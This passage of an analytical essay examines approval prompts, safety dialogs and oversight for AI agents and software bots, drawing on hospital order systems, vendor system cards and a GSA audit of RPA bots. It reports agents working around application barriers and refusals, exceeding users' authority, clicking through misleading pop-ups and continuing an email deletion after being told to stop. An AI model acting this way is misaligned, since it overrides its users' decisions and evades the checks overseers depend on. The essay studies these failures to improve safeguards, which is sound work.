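The main uncertainty is whether doctors will do so. A doctor who has signed a hundred good drafts has good reason to expect the next one to be good. Wachter told GBH that people defer to technology because "we've gotten so used to it being righter than we are". He was talking about older systems, and the problem should grow as drafts improve.

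Salber describes a friend who countersigned a resident's note using a standard template. The template stated that he had examined the patient, but the patient had gone to surgery before he could. When the case went badly, he was accused of lying in the medical record. Salber considers it sloppy paperwork, which seems fair, but the signature made his friend answerable for a sentence he had not written and probably had not read. A doctor who signs an AI draft takes the same risk with every line.

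The draft could also prevent errors. A tool that looked at the San Francisco boy's previous orders would probably have proposed one tablet, with the unit already correct, and the resident would not have typed 160 into the wrong field. But relying on past orders would be dangerous for a patient whose dose should change, for example because her kidneys had begun to fail.

### Putting an agent in front of the same dialogs

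A computer-use agent raises a harder problem, because it can sign orders as well as draft them. If a doctor lets an agent work through her login, it can press the final button, and the record will show that she authenticated an order she may never have seen. A hospital could address this by applying the scribe's rule and giving the agent a non-person account that can save orders but not sign them.

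The wrong-patient trials tested people, so this example about agents is inferred from how the dialogs work. Suppose a doctor tells an agent to order a scan for Maria Lopez, and the hospital has two patients with that name. The agent opens the wrong record, and a dialog asks for the patient's initials, gender and age. The agent reads "M.L., female, 64" from the top of the screen, types it in and continues.

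An agent that copies the patient's details from the header passes the test without checking anything, because the details come from the same record it is supposed to verify. Clinicians in the Bronx could also copy from the header, but a doctor who has just seen a woman in her thirties may notice the number 64 as she types it. The dialog works by making her compare the screen with her memory of the patient. An agent has no such memory unless its instructions include the patient's age, so retyping is unlikely to be much better than a single click for an agent.

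The 2.5-second delay would probably do even less, because the harness can wait and take another screenshot without using the time to think, as a person might. Photographs help a doctor who has met the patient but would be little use to an agent that has only a name. More distinctive names for newborns should still help, because they change the information itself and do not depend on anyone's attention.

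A hospital could design a better check for agents by including the patient's record number, taken from a wristband or an appointment list, in the doctor's instruction. Before every order, the harness would compare that number with the one on the open record. Because the check would be ordinary code, it would not become less reliable over a night shift. It would catch the error every time the agent opened the wrong Maria Lopez's record, but not when the doctor had given the agent the wrong number, for much the same reason that the nurse's scan did not catch the wrong dose.

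An agent should be interrupted less often than a doctor, and interruptions caused four-fifths of the wrong-patient orders that Adelman's group investigated. Colleagues don't stop an agent to ask about another patient, and a hospital can run each patient's orders in a separate window. This advantage disappears if the agent shares the doctor's screen, because she might switch to another record between two of the agent's screenshots. Agents also still misclick, as Dong's step-by-step scoring of computer tasks showed, so choosing the neighbouring name in a list, which was a minor cause of errors for people, might be a larger one for agents.

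Drug alerts are where I would expect an agent to do best, so long as somebody asks it to read them.

A current model can identify 38½ tablets as a strange dose for a boy who normally takes one, and it can check the thousandth alert as carefully as the first. It also has no reason to worry, as the nurse did, about looking foolish or bothering a busy colleague.

The agent's instructions could easily undo this advantage. A doctor who is used to dismissing 95% of alerts may tell the agent to clear them all, just as the clerk did with the payment warnings. A warning like the one about the antifungal drug, which disappeared at the next key press, could also appear and disappear within a single batch of actions. If the hospital instead has the agent pass every alert to the doctor, she has to deal with them all again and may tire of the agent's questions too.

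The agent would be more useful if it investigated each alert and passed on only the serious ones, with the reason. Wachter similarly suggested in 2015 that computers could learn which alerts clinicians always dismiss and stop showing them. But tired people made those dismissals, and a system trained on them at UCSF might have learned that doctors ignore dose alerts and hidden the one that mattered. An agent should judge alerts against the patient's record and known dose limits, and hospital pharmacists should regularly check a sample of the alerts the agent held back.

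Hard stops would still be useful, although an agent might look for a way around them. Clinicians who could open only one record borrowed a colleague's login, and Anthropic has reported that Claude sometimes works around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent that could not order 38 tablets at once might place several smaller orders. To prevent this, the system would have to limit the patient's total daily dose as well as the dose in each order.

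Hospitals would also need a new way to count these errors. The retract-and-reorder measure depends on the same clinician noticing a mistake and correcting it. If an agent orders a scan for the wrong patient and does not notice, the measure does not count the error. Nor does it count the error if the doctor notices and places the order again from her own account, because the two orders come from different accounts. Spector and colleagues also exclude orders generated by computers, which might remove an agent's orders from the count.

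A hospital could therefore introduce agents, see its wrong-patient rate fall and conclude that care had become safer, when fewer people were catching mistakes. Spector and colleagues suggest extending the method to orders that one clinician places and another cancels, such as an intern's order cancelled by a supervisor. That version would suit agents better. A doctor who corrects an AI draft before signing leaves no order to retract, so the hospital should also keep the original draft beside the signed order.

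## Approval prompts in products that operate a computer for the user

A hospital can decide which alerts an agent passes on to the doctor, but most people who use an agent leave that choice to the company that made it. When the agent meets a warning in an application, the product can answer the warning itself, ask the user, or stop. If it asks, it shows an approval prompt, such as "May I send this payment?" The user's reply may be the only human decision between the original instruction and the result.

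### Which actions need a question

OpenAI set the pattern for approval prompts in January 2025 with Operator, an early agent that worked in a web browser. The *Operator System Card* lists refusals of high-risk tasks, confirmation prompts before critical actions, and monitoring as safeguards. OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT later that year.

OpenAI's guide for developers now sorts actions into three levels. At the first, the user must take over to complete the last step of changing a password or to get past a paywall or a browser's security warning. At the second, the agent must ask the user every time, immediately before acting. This level includes payments, deletions, changes to account permissions, new software, medical care, and anything the agent sends or submits in the user's name. At the third, the user's original instruction can count as approval if it clearly covers the action.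 This level includes logging in to a site, uploading a file, and accepting "are you sure?" warnings like the one in the invoice example.

The levels overlap when one of those warnings guards a deletion, as with the dialog "Are you sure you want to delete 400 files?" Presumably the stricter rule applies, so the agent asks its user about the deletion and then clicks through the dialog. That works if the agent's question includes everything in the dialog. If the agent asks only "May I delete the old files?", the user never learns that there are 400 of them.

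Anthropic started with a much blunter rule in Claude Code, its programming assistant. By default, Claude Code asked the user before every command and every file change, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. Claude Code mostly types commands instead of clicking, so it is not strictly a computer-use agent, but Anthropic has published unusually detailed data on how people answer its prompts. In August 2026, the company made "auto mode" the default on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automatic check reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps.

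Google and Microsoft had each published a design for approval prompts by the end of 2025, and may have changed their rules since. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* describes a model that Google offered to developers with a separate safety service that assesses each proposed action. Google's developer documentation requires developers to ask the user about any action the service marks as needing confirmation. Microsoft trained Fara-7B, a small experimental model, to stop at what it calls critical points, where the next step needs the user's personal data or consent and cannot easily be undone.

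In these designs, different parts of the system decide when to ask the user for approval. OpenAI trains its model to follow a written policy, so the model decides when to ask, and Microsoft's Fara-7B works in a similar way. Google's service and Anthropic's auto mode check the model from outside. Claude Code's old prompts came from ordinary program code, which prompted the user every time because it could not judge whether approval was needed.

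### How reliably the models ask

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.98 out of 1 for confirming financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for other actions that need confirmation. These scores had barely changed over several generations of models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports less reassuring results from harder tests, set in imitation workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software, where ambiguous instructions and similar-looking records made mistakes easy. OpenAI ran the tests with and without the confirmation policy that its users get by default.

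| Share of tests with an unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy made a large difference to the older model and a small one to the newer model, which was already cautious without it. It did not reduce Astra's data leaks. OpenAI designed the tests to provoke errors, so ordinary users should see far fewer, but a 4.3% rate of unauthorised transactions is still high for a product that can access a bank account. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so these figures describe the previous model.

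Two other tests in the same system card are directly relevant to application dialogs. In the first, OpenAI recorded whether a model looked for a way around a barrier it had just met in its working environment, such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. In the second, another model within the agent's own product had reviewed a command and refused it. Sol tried to get around that refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none.

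Both models complied with their own product's refusals much more than with an application's. A company that relies on warnings in its payments software is therefore relying on the weaker barrier. However, the tests used different tasks, and the second model's refusal explicitly told the agent not to attempt anything similar, which an ordinary error message does not. OpenAI also notes that the application test mostly involved low stakes and left out other safeguards that would have stopped many of the attempts.

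### What users do with the prompts

Approval prompts are useful only if someone reads them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93% and concludes that human review is not working as designed.

Users may be approving requests without paying attention, but a high approval rate doesn't establish that. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.9% of requests. Measuring attention requires planting harmful requests and checking whether users notice them.

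Anthropic tested approval prompts with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on a coding task in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

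If an employee answers 100 prompts a day for 220 working days a year, that makes 22,000 prompts. If one in a thousand is a harmful request, the employee will see 22 harmful requests a year.

| Who reviews the requests | Share of harmful requests caught | Harmful requests that pass in a year |
|---|---|---|
| A person early in a session | 17% | 18 |
| A person at the average in Anthropic's test | 13.6% | 19 |
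| A person after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 21 |
| The automatic check | 89% | 2 |

At five seconds a prompt, the employee would spend about 31 hours a year on approvals and catch three harmful requests, or roughly one every ten hours. The assumption that one request in a thousand is harmful affects the number of harmful requests but not the share that the employee approves, which depends only on attention.

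Adding a person to the automatic check would have cut the share of commands that got through only from 11.0% to 10.4%. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught just six of those, so the two reviews were far from independent.

The testers may have been less careful than real users, because a dangerous command in a practice environment couldn't harm anything of theirs, though people usually try harder when they know someone is watching. Anthropic also ran the comparison on its own product, and has a commercial interest in customers letting Claude work for hours without interruption. These factors don't come close to explaining the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but independent researchers should repeat the test, preferably with prompts about payments and messages. Most people would find "Pay $14,800 to a new account?" easier to judge than a shell command.

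### Why Anthropic turned to automatic screening

Anthropic's stated reason was that people were already switching the prompts off. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, and says that some avoided it by using a setting that disables every prompt. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed, and nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that approved some commands in advance. Most of those rules allowed practically anything. Hospital alert overrides follow the same pattern, except that doctors usually cannot turn the alerts off.

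Auto mode allows routine actions without asking the user. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the product returns to manual prompts. In an example Anthropic gives from its own offices, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

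Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly based on the work they were doing.

### Agents that carry on past warning signs

Screening and prompts would matter less if agents reliably stopped on their own when something looked wrong. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) tested this with BLIND-ACT, a set of 90 computer tasks in which a sensible assistant would pause. In some tasks, the danger lay in the context, as when a user asked the agent to send a picture to a nine-year-old niece and the picture was violent. Others left out information the agent needed. A third group contained contradictions, such as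 an instruction to improve security by disabling the firewall.

An AI judge, which agreed with human reviewers about 94% of the time, decided whether each agent had set out to pursue the goal regardless. Across nine models, the agents did so in 80.8% of tasks on average, from 63.3% for Claude Opus 4 to 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1. They fully carried out the harmful course in only 41.3% of tasks, partly because some goals were impossible and the smaller models often failed at whatever they tried. Telling the agents to consider safety and context lowered the 80.8% average to 65.2%, and telling them to reflect before each action lowered it to 61.4%.

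The researchers refined the tasks until they reliably provoked this behaviour, so the 80.8% figure does not measure how often it happens in everyday work. The models they tested also date from 2025 or earlier. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models on a separate set of 300 tasks. All the instructions were harmless, and the danger appeared only during the work. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did something harmful at least once in three attempts on 73.0% of tasks, and Claude 4.5 Opus did so on nearly half.

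Fifty of those tasks involved misleading pop-up windows, which closely resemble confirmation dialogs. Sonnet clicked the trusting option in 94% of them and Opus in 44%. Ding and colleagues also found that the models were mostly cautious in the first few steps and rarely became cautious again later. This is a problem for confirmation dialogs, which tend to appear at the end of a task, just before an action takes effect.

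The most recent evidence comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their users' instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks. In one, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts the user's confidential code there under the user's name. They ran every task with four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses. The agents worked mostly through commands and software tools, not a screen.

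The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and harness and 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning made no overall difference. In matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when given hidden malicious instructions (17.6%), perhaps because developers have trained their models heavily to resist attacks.

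Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the harness, the reasoning effort and the subject of the task. Asking may not account for all of it, since agents that ask may be more careful in general. The 14.0% deserves as much attention as the difference, because the simulated user refused every request to go beyond the instruction. An agent that asked and still overstepped had therefore either asked about something else or gone ahead after being told no.

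That simulation also didn't account for user fatigue. If people read payment prompts no better than Anthropic's testers read commands, they would refuse only about 13% of bad payments, even if the model asked before 98% of payments.

The scores in these three studies do not establish a trend, because the tasks and the definitions of failure differ. OpenAI used the same tests to compare Sol and Astra, and found a real improvement within one company's models. Zhang and colleagues tested Sol but not Astra, so newer models might well do better on their tasks.

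### People watching an agent at work

A user can also supervise the whole task instead of waiting for questions. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested supervision on websites with dark patterns, designs that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. Examples include a pre-ticked box that shares personal data and an extra item slipped into a shopping basket.

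The researchers first ran six agents alone on 16 such sites. The agents resisted false urgency and attempts to shame them, apparently because they took the shortest path and ignored the rest of the page. They did badly when protecting the user took an extra step. Two of them noticed the pre-ticked box but left it ticked because the task did not require them to change it. One of these also saw a duplicate item in the basket and checked out anyway. Only the two commercial products stopped to ask the user, Operator in five of the 16 tasks and Anthropic's equivalent in four.

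Then 22 people each did eight of the tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight, watching a recording they could pause or abandon. Supervisors did better than people working alone on ten of the dark patterns, the same on four and worse on two. With the pre-ticked box, 80% of supervisors avoided the trap, compared with 33% of people working alone. With a site that falsely implied visitors had to register, the figures were 25% and 40%. Each percentage is based on about a dozen people or fewer, so the individual results are rough.

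Supervisors did better than people working alone, even though they noticed slightly fewer dark patterns. They often avoided one by abandoning the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. They also tended to look only where the agent was looking. One participant said of the alternatives on a shopping page, "I did not even see other ones."

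A user who approves an agent's choice of product has therefore agreed to that product, but may never have compared it with others. The participants did nearly always examine the agent's work when it explicitly asked them to, for instance before placing an order. But watching a short recording for a study is easier than supervising an agent every day, and Anthropic's data suggest that users' attention would fade.

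### The email deletion in February 2026

An approval rule can also fail before anyone sees a prompt. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a case from 23 February. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

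Yue's real inbox was much larger. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long jobs the harness condenses the earlier part of the conversation. The condensed version seems to have left out the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting. Yue used a phone to tell it to stop, but it kept going until Yue ran to the computer.

When Yue asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered the instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". This is poor evidence of what happened, because the question had just reminded the agent of the rule. A model that had lost the instruction could easily produce the same reply.

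Yue's instruction was one sentence in a long conversation, and it stopped working once that sentence was lost. If the harness had required a click from Yue before every deletion, the size of the inbox would not have mattered. Letting the agent read mail but not delete it would have been safer still. OpenAI's confirmation policy also relies on the model following text, but that text is in a standing instruction from the company, which a harness can supply again at every step.

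Yue called it a "rookie mistake", but testing on a small inbox first was a careful step, and nothing on the screen would have shown that the rule was gone.

### Who takes the blame for an approval

Yue was what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

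One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which many early accounts blamed the operators. A control room light indicated that a valve was closed when it was stuck open, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it.

A user who answers an approval prompt did not choose its wording, cannot see most of what the agent has done, and may have answered fifty other prompts that afternoon. Yet the user is on record as having clicked Approve. Zhang and colleagues point out that people may be held responsible for what their agents do, particularly at work. If 86% of professional testers approve an obviously dangerous command, an employee who does the same has made an ordinary mistake, and most of the responsibility should lie with whoever designed a process that relied on the employee to catch it.

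The argument has limits, because Elish's operators mostly worked with systems their employers had chosen. Someone who installs an agent at home, gives it access to a bank account and turns off the prompts has made several decisions, and it would be odd to treat that person as a bystander. An employer that requires staff to use an agent and approve its actions quickly has much weaker grounds for blaming them.

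Defenders of prompts reply that products use them badly, and that people do pay attention to prompts that are few, specific and well timed. Anthropic's data gives this some support. The same users who reject 3% of permission requests reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. A plan appears once, in plain language, when it is still easy to change course. Many of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans. For risky steps, OpenAI similarly advises developers in its guide to have the agent finish the safe work first and group closely related actions into one question. For the forged invoice, a good prompt would show the amount and point out that the account number differs from the one on file.

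Showing few approval prompts is not enough, however. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when fatigue could not explain much. What a prompt contains probably matters more than how many prompts there are, though no study here has varied the two separately.

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking the user instead what should change and what must stay the same. To postpone a briefing by a day, for example, the calendar entry and the team announcement must change, but a flight booking must not. In the prototype, a separate model then checks the screen to see whether both conditions hold. In a study with 37 people, participants felt more able to recover from errors than with a chat interface, but the researchers kept the agent's actions identical in both, so the study measured confidence, not safety. The check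 also comes after the agent has acted, which is fine for calendar changes but too late for most payments.

Automatic screening also affects blame. If auto mode lets a harmful action through, no user has clicked Approve, and the last human decision was the original instruction. That makes it harder to blame the failure on a user's moment of inattention and easier to ask why the developer's check missed it. But Anthropic says the check reduces risk without eliminating it, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A company that follows this advice should show the reviewer only those changes and keep an exact copy of the prompt.

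## Software bots with user accounts at the US General Services Administration

After an action, an organisation depends on its audit logs, and a log entry is useful only if someone knows who or what was using the account. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and buys supplies for other agencies, has faced this problem since 2018, when it began using bots that sign in to its systems, copy data, fill in forms and send emails. By December 2022 it had 119 bots in use and had retired another 24.

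Most of these bots are robotic process automation (RPA) scripts with fixed steps, which should make them easier to control than AI agents. GSA wrote detailed rules for the bots, but an audit by its independent Office of Inspector General (OIG) later found that staff often had not followed those rules.

### How the rules tie a bot to a person

GSA's *IT Security Procedural Guide* (2023) treats bots as regular users of the agency's network. An attended bot runs while an employee is present and uses that employee's login. The employee, whom the guide calls the bot's custodian, starts the bot, supplies the password and signs rules of behaviour. An unattended bot runs alone on a server and has a non-person account. A separate program stores the account's password and changes it frequently.

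When an attended bot changes a record, the log therefore shows the custodian's name, though the custodian may have been doing something else at the time. The guide lists being able to do other work while the bot runs in the background as a benefit for users. An entry under a non-person account shows that software acted, but it may not show which automation, because the guide allows several automations to share an account if they need the same permissions. Automations that need more than a standard user's permissions must use a separate account.

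Only attended bots have a custodian, but every bot has a process owner, who defines its business purpose, and a project owner, who is accountable for the automation. GSA's *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* recommends a simpler arrangement to other agencies, with a sponsor and a custodian for each bot. Federal News Network describes the sponsor as the accountable executive and the custodian as the person who oversees the bot from day to day. This split makes sense because an executive is unlikely to read a bot's logs. The playbook supports a White House budget office memo, quoted in GSA's *Are you securing your digital workforce* (2021), which requires agencies to keep the identities of such software "distinguishable, auditable, and consistently managed". An attended bot that uses its custodian's login is hard to reconcile with the requirement that identities be distinguishable.

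Before a bot goes live, its developers record a video of it working, with a voice-over explaining each action. They also submit a privacy assessment, a description of the process and a risk questionnaire. If every answer on the questionnaire's list of risks is no, the bot counts as simple and one security officer can approve it. If any answer is yes, the bot is complex, and a security manager and the owners of all the systems it will use must also approve it. For complex bots with non-person accounts, reviewers use the video to work out which permissions the bot needs. Any later change that affects security or connects the bot to another system requires a new review.

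This procedure works well for a script, because a reviewer who has watched the video and read the workflow has seen nearly everything the bot will do. The guide allows AI-based bots only by exception, with extra approval from the security manager and the agency's chief information security officer.

### Checks that nobody carried out

Approval covers a bot's launch, but an earlier version of the guide, issued in March 2020, also set rules for the time a bot was running. GSA OIG's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024) assessed the agency against that version, which GSA replaced with the 2023 guide during the audit.

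| Rule in the 2020 guide | What the auditors found | What the 2023 guide requires |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor each bot for signs that it is reading, writing or moving more data than authorised | The programme never developed the ability to do this | Developers describe an unattended bot's expected behaviour "where possible and practical" |
| Custodians review activity logs every week | Custodians never had access to the logs | Nothing |
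| Review each bot's security controls and activities every year | The programme did not complete the reviews | A yearly review of privacy paperwork, and a review of each bot when the whole platform's authorisation expires |
| Update the security plan of every system that a complex bot uses | None of the 16 plans examined met the requirement | "Suggested actions" |

The log reviews are the most troubling item. For almost three years, GSA's rules held named employees responsible for spotting their bots' errors, but GSA never let those employees see the logs. If a bot had corrupted a set of records during that time, its custodian would have been the obvious person to blame, but would have had a strong defence because they couldn't check what the bot had done.

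RPA managers told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic and should never have been in the guide. That may be true of the automatic monitoring, which needed tools the agency did not have, but it is less convincing for the log reviews. Spending 15 minutes a week on each of 119 bots would have taken custodians about 1,550 hours a year, less than one full-time job. GSA claimed in its financial report for 2020 that its bots saved more than 240,000 hours a year. Even at an hour per bot per week, the reviews would have taken less than 3% of that time.

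The auditors started work in October 2022, and GSA published the new guide in February 2023. In the auditors' view, managers in some cases "chose to weaken controls rather than ensure that existing controls were followed". GSA replied that the changes "ensured bots operate securely initially and on an ongoing basis". The auditors answered that GSA had dropped requirements when told that staff weren't meeting them.

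An agency can have good reasons to drop a rule that nobody follows. Anyone who read the 2020 guide would have believed that custodians were checking the logs, and the 2023 guide at least does not give that impression. But GSA removed the checks without first assessing what the bots needed or replacing the checks with anything comparable. It also kept the heading "Bot Annual Review" above the much weaker yearly check, so a hurried reader might think the old review was still in place.

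### Security plans that left out the bots

Every federal computer system has a security plan, which describes how the agency protects the system and what connects to it. The auditors selected 20 of the 119 active bots, found that they used 16 systems, and read the plans for all 16. None described the bots' access in the way the guide required. Seven did not mention bots, and ten failed to list and authorise the non-person accounts. The auditors chose the 20 bots by judgement, not at random, so they did not extend the result to the rest of the agency. However, they had reviewed the plans for 16 of the 21 GSA systems that bots used.

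If an investigator finds strange entries in one of the seven systems whose plans don't mention bots, the plan gives her no reason to suspect software. If the entries come from an attended bot, they also carry an employee's name, so she will start by questioning the employee.

No one at GSA had clearly taken responsibility for updating the plans. RPA managers said it was outside their responsibilities, resources and authority, although the guide required them to make sure it happened. The owners of each system are formally responsible for its plan, but they can describe only the bots they know about. The 2020 guide had stopped requiring their approval, or plan updates, for simple bots. This helps to explain the gaps but does not excuse them, because GSA's general security policy separately requires plans to document all data flows. The auditors thought the RPA managers were best placed to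 tell system owners which bots were using their systems. The chief information security officer and the RPA security manager later agreed that the programme should track the updates.

GSA responded to this finding, too, by removing the requirement to update the plans. The security manager said system staff should update them at their own discretion and only if necessary. After reading the auditors' report, the agency promised to make the updates compulsory again.

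### Access that outlasted the bots

GSA had assigned 56 custodians to the 24 retired bots. It failed to remove access for 55 of them within 14 days, the limit the auditors took from the agency's access policy. Two custodians kept access to one bot, which handled Social Security numbers, for more than four months after GSA retired it. Seven others kept access to a similar bot for almost ten months. Eight of the 55 still had access when the auditors checked, and managers then removed it promptly.

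GSA had not removed any of the 13 developers' access to the retired bots or to the systems and data behind them. The data included personal, financial and procurement information. The programme's director said that the people who set up the programme had not considered how to retire a bot.

GSA also kept poor records of removing custodians' access. Managers had used informal channels to request removals and kept no proper record of the requests. They could not produce documents confirming the removal for three custodians, and other documents contradicted each other. This created a slightly different attribution problem, because GSA could not reliably establish who had been able to run a given bot at a given time. An investigator would need to know that before determining who did run it.

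GSA objected that its policy requires staff only to notify account managers within 14 days, and sets no deadline for removing the access. It seems to be right about the wording, since the auditors themselves quote the policy as a rule about notification. But the objection does little to justify delays of four and ten months, or the cases where developers never lost their access. The agency also argued that it reduces the risk by disabling retired bots promptly. But a developer who still has access to the payment system a bot used can log in directly, even after the bot is disabled.

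In June 2023 the programme introduced a process for removing custodians' access within 30 days. The auditors criticised it because it did not match the 14-day policy, did not appear in the guide and did not cover developers.

### Whether the bots did any damage

The auditors warned that a bot could wrongly delete or overwrite thousands of records before anyone noticed. GSA called this "technically impossible" and said that its controls stop a bot from deleting or overwriting data "unless specifically programmed to do so". The auditors replied that the warning was background, not a finding, and that they had based it on a 2020 guide from a group GSA had founded. According to the guide, a single automation may process tens of thousands of transactions in a batch, and correcting its errors can create a lot of work.

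GSA's answer covers a bot that starts deleting things for no reason, but not one that a developer has told to delete old records and that selects the wrong ones because of a mistake in the script. Most software errors are of the second kind.

The audit reports no case in which a GSA bot damaged data, which is mildly reassuring, and fixed scripts with limited permissions may well be quite safe. But custodians could not read the logs, and nobody was monitoring the bots against their expected behaviour, so GSA could have missed errors that caused no obvious trouble.

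### Savings that the agency could not demonstrate

GSA had the same difficulty proving that the bots were useful. In November 2023, the inspector general called its claim of more than 240,000 hours a year inaccurate and unreliable, and reported that GSA had never checked the hours with the employees who used the bots. The claim covered just over 70 bots, which works out at up to 3,400 hours each, or more than one and a half full-time jobs. An unattended bot could conceivably do that much, since it can work at night. GSA also had not tracked each bot's cost, so it could not tell whether the programme was saving money.

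GSA OIG's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (June 2026) followed up on the auditors' requests for a process to evaluate each bot's performance and for records of development costs. After examining documents and doing limited testing, the auditors concluded that the chief financial officer's staff had taken appropriate action. The review's two-sentence conclusion does not include a corrected figure, so the 240,000 hours have never been replaced by a verified number.

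The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had a similar problem on a smaller scale. It reported 14 bots that saved 13,644 hours a year as of March 2022. According to Federal Times' *Software bots less effective than HUD claimed, watchdog says* (2023), the department's inspector general found seven distinct bots and 1,015 hours saved, about 7% of the hours reported. The error in the number of bots matters more for accountability than the error in hours, because a department that counts twice as many bots as it has will struggle to say who owns each one or which accounts it should have closed.

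### The recommendations since 2024

The inspector general made seven recommendations in the security audit, and GSA's chief financial officer and chief information officer accepted all of them. Four were still open on 31 March 2026, according to GSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) and GSA's *Semiannual Management Report to Congress*. GSA had originally promised to finish them by 31 July 2025 and had moved the date to 31 August 2026. None of the ten most recent publications in GSA OIG's *Audit Reports*, dated from late August to 10 November 2026, is a follow-up to the security audit.

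The three recommendations that no longer appear on the lists called for GSA to write procedures. These were to require plan updates when it approves a bot, make system owners consider whether their security controls need changing, and set up a full process for removing access. The open recommendations mostly involve checking what already exists. They call for GSA to assess whether its monitoring works, enforce its own guide, and review the plans of all systems that bots use, of which there were 21 at the time of the audit. Reviewing 21 plans seems unlikely to take more than two years unless nobody regards it as their job.

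The inspector general has confirmed that GSA can now evaluate its bots' savings, but the work on monitoring their activity was unfinished when last reported. The savings audit came out about eight months earlier and called for less work, which partly explains the difference.

### Which rules suit AI agents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the security standards that federal agencies follow, has started work on identities for AI agents but has not issued final guidance. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project in February. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, run by NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), still invites comments. "SI",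 for super intelligence, is the page's new term for AI. The most useful document so far is NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post based partly on the responses.

NIST's engineers argue that an agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. GSA's unattended bots roughly meet that standard, but its attended bots do not. Lending a login to a script is a limited risk because the custodian knows what the script will do. An agent with the same login can do anything the employee can, and NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action so that they can't later deny it. An agency should therefore give an agent its own account even when an employee is present. The log should also record whose instruction the agent was following.

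Agents should not share accounts. If two scripts use one account, an investigator can often tell them apart by what they did, for example because one always updates addresses and the other always sends invoices. This is harder with two agents, because each might do either task.

GSA's approval procedure needs more changes. A video of an agent at work shows what it did on one occasion, and the agent may do the same task differently the next day. Reviewers can still approve what the account is able to do. For example, an agent that handles invoices might be able to read them and prepare payments, but not change the bank details on file. These limits matter more for agents than for bots, which were restricted mainly by their scripts. GSA could say that its bots delete only what a developer has programmed them to delete, but no developer specifies an agent's deletions in advance. NIST's engineers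 warn that agents with broad access may use unexpected tools or data and could delete entire datasets.

The rule that a changed bot needs a new review still makes sense, but an agency may not notice when an AI agent changes. Unlike a script, which a developer has to edit, the model behind an agent can change when its supplier updates it, without anyone at the agency touching it. The agency could ask the supplier to keep the version fixed, and could review each upgrade as a new bot.

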